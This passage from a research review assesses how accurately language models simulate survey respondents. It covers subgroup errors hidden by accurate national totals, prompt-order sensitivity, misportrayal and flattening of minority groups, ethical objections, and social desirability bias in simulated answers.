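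The errors were much larger on less familiar questions. They were 8.8 points on statehood for Washington, DC, 10.1 on voting for a new party's candidate, and 11.0 on trade-offs in the federal budget. The largest error, 12.8 points, was on how much people had heard about the US strike on Venezuela in January 2026, which happened after GPT-5.4 was trained.

An earlier Verasight test with GPT-4o mini gave a similar result. The simulation missed Trump approval by about 4 points, but on a new question about zoning rules and housing, it put the wrong side ahead.

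The model may have remembered past polls, but it could also have inferred the answers from party, ideology and past vote. The researchers had supplied all three, which together account for over 95% of the variation in presidential approval and congressional vote. Even a simple rule that Republicans approve of Trump and Democrats do not would have come fairly close. In either case, the model's success on the two most familiar questions was a poor guide to its performance on the other fourteen.

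Morris and colleagues also tried a version that used the model's own estimate of national opinion to adjust the simulated answers. They asked the model directly for the national percentages, as in a no-persona query. They then shifted every simulated person's probability p by the same amount c on the log-odds scale:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = log(p / (1 − p)) + c.

They chose c so that the new total was halfway between the simulated result and the direct estimate. This improved accuracy, especially on difficult questions about recent events, but applying the same number to everyone adds no information about any one person. If two equally large parties are simulated at 70% and 30%, setting c to about 0.48 raises the total from 50% to 60%, and the parties to 79% and 41%, regardless of what their real members think. With a suitable c, the total can take any value between 0% and 100%, so this method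 could match any poll exactly.

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the adjusted version is partly a forecast of the national result. They also gave the simulated people current news, which made most results worse. The simulated people treated the national picture in the news summary as an instruction for how each of them should answer, so their answers became more alike.

Sellers can rule out memorized results by testing on a client's unpublished survey, as Aaru does. But a model that can estimate national opinion well in general could still pass that test without simulating anyone, so the test also needs a comparison with the model's answers when it is given no personas.

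### Trying prompts until one matches

A researcher can also reach the right total by trying several prompts. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, a January 2026 draft, Shor, Kennedy and Austin tested how much the order of the attributes in a persona prompt matters. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 30 policy questions as each of 200 respondents from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study. They repeated this 100 times, shuffling the order of the attributes but keeping the information and wording the same.

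The share who would allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. Support for reducing police spending ranged from 36% to 52%, so only some orders produced a majority. For 26 of the 30 questions, the highest and lowest results were 6 to 12 points apart.

Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. With 200 simulated people, randomness alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 3.3 points on the abortion question, and the observed standard deviation was 4.0. But a researcher looking for a match can exploit either kind of variation.

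Suppose a poor method has a 20% chance of landing within 3 points of the real total. If a researcher tries ten versions whose results are independent, the chance that at least one lands that close is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If the researcher reports only a version that did, the match provides almost no evidence that the method works.

Cummins found this problem with newer models as well. He tried 252 combinations of model, settings, demographic detail and question format on two psychological scales that 85 real people had completed. How closely a combination matched the distribution of answers on one scale was not significantly related to how closely it matched the other. A combination chosen because it matches one question may therefore do badly on another.

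Cummins also examined the correlation between the two scales. He repeatedly split the real respondents into two halves and checked whether a simulation came closer to one half's correlation than the other half did. In 99.7% of the splits, at least one of the many simulations came closer. The most successful combination came closer in 89% of the splits in which it could be scored, and its prompts contained no demographic information. With so few respondents, the real correlations varied a lot between halves, which made it easier for a simulation to come closer than the other half.

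In a second study, Cummins repeated Argyle and colleagues' test of whether simulated survey answers relate to one another as human answers do. Across 66 alternative set-ups, the correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and the effect of attribute order on current models is less clear. Kumagae and Kaneko shuffle the attributes for each simulated person, so their results do not depend on one order. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) keeps 31 attributes in the same order and acknowledges that this may have affected its results.

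*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested a related choice, the order of the answer options, with personas played by GPT-6 Sol. On seven policy questions, the average gap from real opinion was 31 points with the original order and 33 with a random order. When the personas had to choose between two positions, the gap was 29 points. The average gap was very large in all three versions and varied little between them.

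## How wrong are subgroups when the national total looks right?

When researchers check a simulation against both national and group results, the errors are usually larger for the groups. *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris 2025) describes Verasight's first test, in which GPT-4o mini answered as 1,500 real adults. The table compares that test with Verasight's 2026 simulation and with two of the models that Shor and colleagues tested on 30 policy questions. All errors are in percentage points.

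| Study | Model | Persona information | Benchmark survey | National error | Subgroup error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | GPT-4o mini | Real demographics, party and ideology | Trump approval, 1,500 US adults, 2025 | 4 | 8 on average by race and age |
| Morris and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Real demographics from census data; estimated party, ideology, past vote, finances and news habits | 16 questions, Verasight surveys, 2025–26 | 6.6 | Democrats 13.8, independents 10.4, Republicans 11.7 |
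| Shor and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Real demographics, party and ideology | 30 policy questions, 2021 Cooperative Election Study | 6.7 | Democrats 20.0, independents 13.6, Republicans 33.3 |
| Shor and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Same as above | Same as above | 8.9 | Democrats 10.4, independents 11.2, Republicans 29.2 |

The figures from Shor and colleagues are medians over their questions, while the others are averages over answer options, so comparing the two errors within a row is safer than comparing studies.

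### Race and age

Morris tested several OpenAI models, whose national errors on Trump approval ranged from 4 to 23 points, and used the best one to study subgroups. Each persona included a real respondent's age, gender, race, education, income, state, ideology and party. The simulation overstated national disapproval of Trump by 5 points, but the errors for some groups were much larger and went in both directions.

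| | Disapprove of Trump (real) | Disapprove of Trump (simulated) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 55% | 60% | +5 |
| Young adults | 68% | 76% | +8 |
| Black adults | 70% | 85% | +15 |
| Adults of "other" race | 60% | 40% | −20 |

In the real survey, disapproval was 15 points higher among Black adults than among the whole public. The simulation exaggerated this difference to 25 points. It also reversed the difference for people in the "other" category, whose disapproval was 5 points above the national figure in the survey but 20 points below it in the simulation. These two errors partly offset each other in the total.

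The correlation between real and simulated results across groups was 0.93. But a correlation mostly reflects whether the model puts the results in the right order, and it can be high even when many of them are off by 10 points or more. When Morris added 50 real respondents and their answers to each prompt, the correlation fell to 0.81 and the national error rose from 4 points to 6.

The average subgroup error on this test is 8 points in Verasight's first report and 10 in its January 2026 report, which also shows errors of up to 30 points in the smallest groups. Both averages are at least double the national error, although some of the error in the smallest groups must be sampling noise in the benchmark.

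Adding more information about each person did not reliably improve accuracy. *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025) added records of whether each respondent had voted in 2024 and, in one version, each respondent's opinion of Trump's tariffs. It compared four set-ups, two of them with GPT-5, on three questions, and a different set-up was the most accurate each time. The most accurate set-up on the congressional vote, with an error of no more than a point, was the least accurate on Trump approval. Subgroup results were again less accurate than the totals.

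National totals tend to be good on these questions, but on many topics even the total is clearly wrong. In its January 2026 test, Verasight had GPT-5.2 answer 52 questions as if it were each of 2,000 real adults. The average national error was 14.5 points, ranging from 12.1 on politics to 23.4 on health care.

Pew Research Center, a nonprofit without Verasight's commercial interest, reached similar conclusions. Chapekis and colleagues found that Pew's digital twins estimated public opinion poorly overall, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of their report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Because Pew's totals were also poor, its study is better evidence of which groups have the largest errors than of how large those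 errors can be when the total is accurate.

### Political parties

Verasight's 2026 simulation was least reliable for the main parties, which are among the most reliable subgroups in a real poll because each has many respondents. Errors were 10.4 to 13.8 points within parties, 7.6 to 9.6 points within education groups, and mostly in the high single digits for race and age groups. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 left the average party error at about 11 points.

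Shor and colleagues found a much larger difference between national and party errors. Gemini 3 Flash's national estimates matched the real majority position on 26 of their 30 policy questions, with a median error of 6.7 points. Its median error among Republicans was 33.3 points.

Errors of this size can cancel out in the national total. About 44% of respondents were Democrats and 27% were Republicans. An error of +20 points among Democrats therefore adds 8.7 points to the national figure, and an error of −33.3 points among Republicans subtracts 9.1.

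Shor and colleagues list results for 31 models, and someone who chose among them by national accuracy could easily pick one that estimates party groups poorly. Gemini 3 Flash tied for third place on median national error, but only two models had a higher party error, which is the average across the three party groups, weighted by size. GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest party error, 14.5 points compared with Gemini 3 Flash's 21.7, although it ranked fifteenth nationally with an error of 10.4 points.

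Across all 31 models, the national and party rankings have a correlation of about 0.6, largely because the weakest models do badly on both. Among the 15 models with the best national results, the correlation is about −0.2, which, with so few models, is close to no relationship. A national total can help researchers rule out a bad model, but in these results it doesn't help them choose among the better ones.

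### Are rare groups the worst?

Shor and colleagues conclude that models do substantially worse on less common groups, such as Black Republicans. Their detailed results for GPT-3.5 Turbo only partly support this. The last column of the table counts the questions on which the model correctly predicted which side the group's majority took.

| Group | Respondents | Average error (points) | Right majority, out of 30 |
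|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 10.3 | 24 |
| Democrats | 7,701 | 17.6 | 27 |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 | 27 |
| Independents | 5,168 | 16.7 | 21 |
| Black independents | 514 | 18.9 | 25 |
| Republicans | 4,804 | 29.5 | 24 |
| Female Republicans | 2,530 | 31.1 | 22 |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 | 15 |

Party explains much more of GPT-3.5 Turbo's error than a subgroup's rarity does. The model's error was about 12 points larger for Republicans than for Democrats, but its error for the Black members of each political group was within about 3 points of its error for the whole group. Its average error was slightly lower for Black Republicans than for Republicans as a whole, and higher for Republican women, who are not rare. In 30 of the 31 models, the largest median party error was among Republicans.

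The last column is more favorable to the paper's claim, but GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly identified the side most Black Republicans favored on only 15 of the 30 questions, no better than chance. One possible reason is that Black Republicans are more evenly divided, so an error of the same size more often changes which side is ahead. With only 121 respondents, the survey itself may also have the wrong side ahead on close questions. Even so, a campaign that wanted to know whether Black Republicans favored a policy would have learned almost nothing from this simulation.

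### Too far apart or too close together?

Most of these studies found that models exaggerate political differences. Shor and colleagues used the 30 answers to place each real and simulated respondent on a single left-right scale. In 26 of the 27 models analyzed this way, the simulated parties were farther apart than the real ones, and in the median model the distance was about three times as large.

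Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found a similar pattern in the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. They had four models answer as real respondents, using personas that included each respondent's party and political views. Politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. The paper used only about 100 simulated respondents per question, so chance may have widened some differences, but not nearly enough to explain this one.

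The same models reproduced overall distributions reasonably well but made the gaps between groups two to four times too large. A team using them to decide which group to target would have picked the wrong one in half of the American cases.

Morris and colleagues found the opposite in Verasight's 2026 simulation. The simulated Democrats were not liberal enough and the Republicans were not conservative enough, so both parties were too close to an even split. This simulation differed from the others in its model, how the model gave its answers, and the source of its persona information.

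The choice of model is the least likely explanation for the exaggeration. Chen and colleagues found exaggeration in two Claude models and two Llama models, and the most capable ones exaggerated at least as much as the smallest. Shor and colleagues found a median excess distance between the parties of 120% for small models and over 260% for large ones. Morris and colleagues also tried a smaller version of GPT-5.4 and a combination of GPT and Claude, and the overall error hardly changed.

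The answer format probably explains part of the difference. Verasight's first simulation collected the single most likely answer for each persona. If a model estimates that 80% of people with a certain background approve of Trump, every persona with that background approves, which pushes the parties apart. The 2026 simulation collected probabilities instead. This removes that source of exaggeration but does not explain why the parties ended up too close together, because accurate probabilities would put them the right distance apart.

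The prompt's wording may have narrowed the distance between the parties further. It instructed the model to give "don't know" a probability of 18% to 35% on less familiar policy questions. If real respondents choose "don't know" less often than that, the extra "don't knows" mostly reduce the share giving each party's most popular answer, which makes the parties look more alike.

The information in the personas is a more convincing explanation. In Verasight's first test and in the studies by Shor and Chen, the personas used the party that real respondents had reported. Morris and colleagues instead estimated party, ideology and past vote from each person's demographics and location, using a separate statistical model for each. If they also drew these attributes independently, a simulated Democrat would be no more likely to have voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 than a simulated Republican with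 the same demographics in the same area.

Suppose, as an invented example, that two parties are equally large, everyone voted for their own party's candidate, and 10% of Democrats and 90% of Republicans approve of Trump. A researcher assigns past votes to the simulated people by tossing a coin. Half of the simulated people in each party are described as having voted for the other party's candidate, and a model might reasonably estimate approval among them at 50%. Approval is then (10 + 50) / 2 = 30% among all simulated Democrats and (90 + 50) / 2 = 70% among all simulated Republicans. The gap between the parties falls from 80 points to 40, but national approval is still 50%.

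This would also explain a result that Morris and colleagues call paradoxical. The simulation did not have the same trouble with Black voters, young people and college graduates, even though these groups lean strongly toward the Democrats. Their race, age and education came from real census records, so only the political attributes could be mismatched.

Morris and colleagues checked the estimated attributes, but they compared only the national totals, which were off by about 3.6 points. Those totals could have been perfect even if the simulated people had the wrong combinations of party and past vote. A better test would be to give GPT-5.4 each respondent's real party and past vote and collect probabilities as before. If the parties' simulated answers were still too close together, the estimated attributes could not be the main cause.

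### Differences that depend on the attribute and the topic

A simulation can exaggerate some differences between groups and understate others. Shor and colleagues found that models relied heavily on party stereotypes, but found much less evidence that the models used other characteristics accurately.

A model may also create differences that do not exist. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changed one demographic attribute in a persona at a time and found that models reacted to every attribute, including in ways that the human data did not support. Adding an attribute to a persona can therefore make a simulated group more distinctive without making it more accurate.

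*Necessary for What?* (2026) found that even when models were given real respondents' profiles, they made groups look more alike than they are, especially groups defined by religion or ethnic origin. The models preserved differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes. So estimated party labels cannot explain every case of compression, even if they are the most likely explanation for Verasight's parties.

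Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, found a different pattern in ten surveys from the United States and Canada. On some questions, three leading models erased differences in people's circumstances, such as their access to services, while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race. Whether the models compressed or exaggerated differences depended on the topic. The models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

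A researcher therefore cannot correct the results by scaling every difference by the same factor. That would leave the groups in the same order, and Ratto found that the models rarely reproduced which groups differed most. Using the survey's average answer for every group was also more accurate overall than using the models' answers for each group.

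## What happens to marginalised groups?

Findings about American parties and racial groups are only a small part of the evidence on minorities. In Singapore, which has a Chinese majority and large ethnic and religious minorities, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that simulated answers were more accurate for personas who were young, male, Chinese and Christian. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026), which summarises the study, reports that accuracy was much lower for Malays aged 35 to 44.

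Chinese Singaporeans dominate any national total, so a simulation that works best for them can look more accurate than it is. But group size does not explain the whole pattern, because Christians are a minority in Singapore, outnumbered by Buddhists. Models are trained on a lot of English-language text by and about Christians, which may have helped the models simulate their views.

### Two ways to get a group wrong

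Simulated opinion can be inaccurate for a marginalised group in two ways. In misportrayal, simulated members express views that real members do not hold, often views that outsiders attribute to them. In flattening, simulated members differ less from one another than real members do. Both can happen even when the group's average answer is exactly right.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Variance |
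|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real members | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 3 | 1.2 |
| Flattened | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3 | 0 |
| Misportrayed | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 3 | 4 |

In the misportrayed version, every simulated member says life is either very easy or very hard, perhaps because outsiders argue about the group in those terms. Only 20% of real members give either answer. The simulated answers also vary more than the real ones, so a researcher who checked only for too little variety would miss the problem.

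Comparing the full distributions would expose both errors here, but not wrong reasons for the answers. If 40% of real blind people and 40% of simulated blind people want more immigration, the percentages match even if every simulated person cites blindness as the reason. On a yes-or-no question, the right percentage also guarantees the right variance, so any remaining flattening can appear only in people's explanations or in how their answers to several questions combine.

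When simulated answers flatten differences within groups, they often also exaggerate differences between groups. Chen and colleagues found that political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in simulated answers. Differences among people with the same politics therefore accounted for about 90% of the variation in real answers, but only 31% to 40% in simulated ones. Chen and colleagues present their results as evidence against flattening, but they use "flattening" to mean shrinking the differences between groups.

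### Group members and their imitators

*Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested for both failures with 3,200 people and four models. It covered 16 American identities based on race, gender, age, disability, and combinations of race and gender. The disability identities were impaired vision, attention deficit disorder and no disability.

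All the questions were open-ended. One asked what it is like to be, for example, a woman in American society today. Others asked about political topics such as immigration, which the researchers chose because real groups disagreed about them most. A third set consisted of small labeling tasks, such as explaining whether a message was offensive.

Some participants answered as themselves, while others imitated a group they did not belong to, such as a White person answering as a Black person. The researchers prompted GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small open models with "Speak from the perspective of [identity] living in America." They collected 100 answers from each source for each group.

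They then removed words that named the identity and converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each model answer, they measured its distance to the closest answer from a real member and to the closest from an imitator. If the model's answers were significantly closer to the imitators', they counted this as misportrayal. They also used five other measures, based on shared words, average similarity or a five-point rating of each answer.

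On the question about what life is like, six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for each group. The models were significantly closer to the imitators in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The two political questions gave 48 comparisons for each group, and the models were significantly closer to the imitators in 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women and 15 for White people. The labeling tasks showed no such effect.

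When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its response included the phrase "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person might imagine a blind person saying something like this.

The result for White people shows that misportrayal is not limited to marginalized groups, though it may harm those groups more. Wang and colleagues give the example of autism. Relatives and carers have often spoken for autistic people and asked for medical treatment, while autistic people's own preference for accommodations and less stigma went unheard. A simulation that repeats the relatives' and carers' view would add to that problem.

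These counts show how consistent the pattern was, but not how large the differences were. The six measures also used the same answers, so 18 results out of 24 are much weaker evidence than 18 separate experiments.

The evidence of flattening was more consistent, with the models' answers less varied than people's for nearly every group and measure. When the researchers sorted each set of 100 answers into five categories, those from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo typically fell into only three. Simulated non-binary people often complained that others ignored their pronouns, while real participants described more complicated situations, including that of someone who used both "he" and "they".

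Wang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as "Darnell Pierre" often brought answers for Black men and women closer to those of real members. It helped less for White people, and it cannot help when a name does not reveal the identity, as with non-binary people and people with impaired vision.
- Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, increased variety. But GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's.
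- For brainstorming, where the aim is a wide range of ideas and not an accurate picture of a group, personas based on hobbies, personality types or even astrological signs gave at least as much variety as demographic ones. Researchers who only want variety can therefore avoid simulating identities altogether.

### Do newer models have the same problems?

Wang and colleagues ran their models in the summer of 2023. The newer studies below test parts of their findings, but none repeats the comparison between members and imitators. The evidence on current models is therefore stronger for flattening than for misportrayal.

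Lam and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to simulate each of 2,012 Singaporeans from the World Values Survey 30 times. The averages on questions about immigration and ethics were moderately accurate, but the answers varied too little. That result is for the whole sample, so it does not show whether minorities' answers lost more variation than the majority's. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found too little variation within groups in an experiment on affordable housing, where one model nearly reproduced how the distance to a proposed project affected homeowners and renters.

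*Tastes without distinction* (2026) found that silicon samples exaggerated the links between cultural tastes and gender or race into stereotypes, and reproduced outdated links between taste and class.

*A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 126 Americans' descriptions of themselves with descriptions from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5. For each person, the models received four versions of a persona, ranging from race alone to a full profile with age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. Race remained the dominant theme in the models' descriptions even with the full profile. Their distinctive words included "heritage" and "ancestors" for Native Americans and "abuela" (grandmother) for Hispanic people. The human participants in every racial group mostly wrote about work, family and daily life.

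The simulated descriptions were also less diverse and more positive. The average sentiment score was 0.81 for Hispanic personas, compared with 0.48 for real Hispanic participants. A researcher looking for hostile language could easily miss these flattering stereotypes.

The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the prompts assigned the models a race while the human participants simply described themselves. But silicon sampling has the same imbalance, since it always defines simulated respondents by a list of demographic attributes, and real respondents rarely begin a survey by thinking of themselves that way.

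### Possible causes

Wang and colleagues attribute misportrayal to how identity appears in training text. Writers seldom state who they are, so a model usually cannot connect a text with its writer's identity. It learns what to write after the words "a blind person" mainly from texts that contain those words, and people who are not blind may have written most of them.

This can happen even if a group's members write a lot. In an invented example, members write 10,000 posts and mention their identity in 2% of them, or 200 posts. Outsiders write 1,000 posts that mention the group. Members then wrote only 200 of the 1,200 posts that name it, or one in six. If 60% of members support a policy but outsiders' posts give the impression that 30% do, a model that reproduces this mix will estimate support at

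(1/6) × 60% + (5/6) × 30% = 35%.

The same reasoning could explain the result for White people, who rarely mention their own race in writing. The experiment with names also supports it, because names are attached to what people write more often than labels are. But names also suggest things like age and social class, so this evidence is indirect. A direct test would train two models on the same text and give only one of them the writers' identities.

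Another possible cause is that models are trained on little text from some groups. Wang and colleagues point out that 37% of the world's population has never used the internet and that some cultures pass on knowledge mainly by speaking. A model trained on little text from a group may use what it has learned about a broader one instead. This would fit the poor results for Malays in Singapore, but it is conjecture, since Tan's comparison did not vary the amount of training text.

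Flattening is more likely to come from later assistant training than from the basic training objective, which Wang and colleagues blame. They say that objective rewards models for the most likely text, but the objection to Li and colleagues' hypothesis applies here too, because a model at that stage scores best by matching the real proportions. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) suggests that assistant training causes flattening because it rewards answers that people like to get from a model, which may differ from their own answers. One of Wang's small models was an "uncensored" version whose developers had removed moralizing examples, and its answers were still too uniform. Moralizing examples are therefore not the only cause, but assistant training could still be responsible, because this model had also gone through assistant-style training.

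### Which minorities fare worst?

In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues compared how five open models and 193 people rated 50 groups defined by combinations of attributes. The models rated groups such as Black, gay and transgender women more negatively than people did, and White, heterosexual, cisgender men more positively. In all five models, accuracy also varied across groups defined by disability, race, nationality, language and social class. The study tested how the models rate groups, not how well they answer as members, so it shows a risk of misportrayal but does not measure misportrayal directly.

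The direction of the error varies. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) compared models' ratings with those of 97 people and found that the models' were generally more positive. Even so, the most negative stereotypes concerned non-binary and bisexual people.

There is less evidence on religious minorities and immigrants. *Necessary for What?* found that models made religious and ethnic groups look too similar. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) tested personas in Bangladesh defined by religion, gender and politics. Human answers scored higher than the models' in every category, but the scores measured how people perceived the personas, not whether the simulated opinions were accurate. The closest evidence on immigrants in this report comes from Arif Khan and colleagues, who found that accuracy varied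 by nationality and language.

Simulated answers are not always less accurate for minorities. In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer ten ANES questions for 23 groups. They measured error with Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as the distributions become more different.

| Group | Average error |
|---|---|
| White | 0.25 |
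| Native American | 0.29 |
| Hispanic | 0.31 |
| Asian | 0.35 |
| Black | 0.63 |

The simulation was least accurate for Black Americans, as in some of the Pew and Verasight polls, but almost as accurate for Native Americans as for White people. The error also varied widely by topic. For Black respondents, it was 1.10 on gay marriage and 0.08 on gun regulation.

Age patterns differ between countries too. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) found the best match in Chile among people aged 45 to 59, whereas in Singapore it was among the young. Accuracy was above 90% on questions about trust but varied widely between items. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also cite Sethi and colleagues, who found no significant linguistic bias in personas written by models.

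A method that works for one minority may not work for another, or even for the same minority on a different topic.

### Groups too small to check

For many groups, benchmark surveys contain too few members to measure these errors. A random survey would need about 40,000 respondents to include 400 members of a group that makes up 1% of the public.

Researchers often merge groups that are too small to analyze. *Llms, Virtual Users, and Bias* (2025) combined small ethnic groups into regional ones, so Hausa people in Nigeria, Oromo people in Ethiopia and Kikuyu people in Kenya all counted as "Sub-Saharan Africa". An accurate result for the region can hide errors for each of these peoples, just as a national total can hide errors for subgroups.

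Deliberately recruiting people from underrepresented groups helps only partly. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues did this and still had only 22 Native Americans and two non-binary people. Only 2% of the participants in the study of sexual and gender minorities were non-binary, although non-binary people were one of its main subjects. Wang and colleagues chose identities partly according to whom they could recruit on Prolific, a website for paid studies, so people without internet access could not take part. Disability has also received little attention, according to *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026), and a single label such as "impaired vision" covers both blind and colorblind people.

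### Can a simulation give people a voice?

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) argues that even an accurate simulation might be objectionable if it replaced people who would otherwise have had a say. The paper reviews 16 papers and products that proposed or tested using models in place of human participants. Eight of these mentioned greater diversity as a benefit, and six mentioned protecting people from harm, for instance in research on suicide.

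Agnew and colleagues accept that better models may fix many technical problems. Their main objection is that accuracy cannot supply representation, inclusion or understanding. Representation requires a process that responds to people's interests as they change. Inclusion requires that participants have some power, such as the power to refuse, withdraw their data, complain or report misconduct. A simulated person can do none of this on a real person's behalf, so control passes to whoever runs the model. Researchers understand an answer partly by imagining themselves in the respondent's place, and they have no such basis for interpreting a model's output.

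This objection is much stronger when a simulation replaces a government's consultation with a community than when it replaces a conventional poll. Poll respondents have little power anyway, since the pollster chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. The ethics statement in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), a paper that develops a simulation method, rules out using simulated answers as a substitute for public consultation or participatory research.

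The best argument for simulating marginalised groups is that surveys already miss many of their members, who are hard to reach, distrust researchers or speak a language the interviewer doesn't. A rough simulation might be better than leaving them out. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) argues that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, and that their main problems are solvable. A simulated pilot would increase participation if it persuaded a researcher to interview a neglected group.

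But this reply is hardest to test for groups that surveys miss, which is where it is most appealing. Without a benchmark survey of a group, nobody can tell whether the simulation gives its members' views or the views outsiders attribute to them. Validating the method on other groups does not solve the problem, because errors vary so much by group and topic.

Some checks need little or no human data. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, had models rate how harmful various claims could be, answering as men, as women or from a neutral perspective. They checked whether the neutral ratings fell between those of men and women, whether the ratings stayed stable when a developer updated the model, and whether gender differences appeared where experts would expect them. No model passed every check. Mistral Large's neutral ratings failed the first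 check on all four divisive topics, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings differed when it answered as men and as women, even for harmless claims such as "A circle is round."

Like the adding-up test described earlier, these checks can only expose bad simulations. Checking against experts' expectations could even do harm when the group is little known. If the experts are outsiders, a simulation that repeats outsiders' stereotypes will match their expectations better than one that gives the members' real views.

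The alternative to simulation is often a guess by a human outsider, and a model may guess better. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, women made much larger errors when predicting men's judgments than men did when predicting their own group's, while the model's error was similar for both sexes. This result supports using a model when researchers cannot recruit a group's members. But researchers can easily recruit men and women, so it is still unknown whether the result holds for groups that surveys miss.

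## Are simulated answers on sensitive topics reliable?

A survey question is sensitive if some people have a reason to hide their true answer. They may want to avoid embarrassment, or they may fear that an employer or the government will learn what they said. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give the answer that other people would approve of. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, treat it as one form of sensitivity bias, which they define as

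δ = π − π*,

where π is the share of people who report an opinion or behavior and π* is the share for whom it is true. In one review they cite, 30% to 70% of people with clinically confirmed drug use underreported it.

According to one theory, people misreport only if they have someone in mind who might judge or punish them, think that person could learn their answer, believe that person prefers a certain answer, and expect negative consequences for giving a different one. A simulated respondent has no neighbors, employer or reputation, but its answers can still lean toward socially approved answers for other reasons.

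Simulated answers on sensitive topics can be unreliable, most likely because developers train models to avoid prejudiced or harmful statements. *Beyond Static Responses*, a 2025 review, describes the resulting survey answers as overly sanitized. A model may also refuse to answer as certain people, which removes their views from the total. People seldom express some opinions in public, so the training text contains few examples of them. The polls in that text also include any bias in what respondents told the pollsters.

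### Which way the errors lean

In an early study from 2024, Sun and colleagues created 5,441 personas by drawing each attribute separately from its distribution in the 2020 ANES. In ten runs, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave Joe Biden 56.6% to 58.0% of the two-party vote, close to the real survey's figure of about 59%. Its answers matched the survey much less closely on ten questions about policy and society. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) attributes such errors to a "harmlessness bias" toward socially desirable answers.

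The size of the errors does not establish social desirability bias, however. Across the 23 groups that Sun and colleagues studied, the average error was 0.54 on racial diversity but 0.55 on the state of the economy, which is not an especially sensitive topic. On admitting refugees, it was only 0.22. To show the bias, a researcher also needs to know whether the errors lean toward the socially approved answer.

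Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, measured this with the same ten questions and newer models. Five people, three of them the authors, first labeled the answer that would make an American look best to others. They agreed on one for every question except the economy. Each set of answers then received a score S from 0 to 1. For questions with unordered options, S is the share choosing the approved answer, and for ordered scales, it is the average position on the scale. The desirability gap is

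D = S(simulated) − S(real).

The average gap was positive for all three models: 0.224 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.117 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.187 for GPT-4.1 mini. The 70B model's average understates the size of its gaps because it leaned toward the approved answer on some questions and away from it on others. Its average gap regardless of direction was 0.178.

The approved answer was also the more left-leaning one on all nine questions, so a positive gap might mean only that the simulated public was too liberal. The table compares GPT-4.1 mini's gaps with the difference in score between real liberals and conservatives.

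| Topic | GPT-4.1 mini's gap | Liberals minus conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Racial diversity | +0.43 | 0.44 |
| Drug addiction | +0.30 | 0.18 |
| Admitting refugees | +0.29 | 0.47 |
| Income inequality | +0.22 | 0.60 |
| Health insurance | +0.20 | 0.56 |
| Gay marriage | +0.15 | 0.47 |
| Climate change | +0.09 | 0.49 |
| Gun regulation | +0.05 | 0.58 |
| Gender roles | −0.05 | 0.05 |

A leftward shift in the model's answers does not fully explain the gaps. Such a shift should produce the largest gaps where liberals and conservatives disagree most, but the gap on guns was tiny. The gap on drug addiction was larger than the difference between liberals and conservatives, so even a sample made up entirely of typical liberals would not have produced it. Politics may still explain much of the gap on other questions, and Chapala and colleagues do not claim to have separated the two causes.

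Some errors make people look worse than they are. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* cites a study in which GPT-3.5 overstated hostility between parties and between racial groups about sevenfold. A persona prompt can make a model answer like a stereotypically hostile partisan, even when the same model gives tolerant answers about policy.

### Changing the wording

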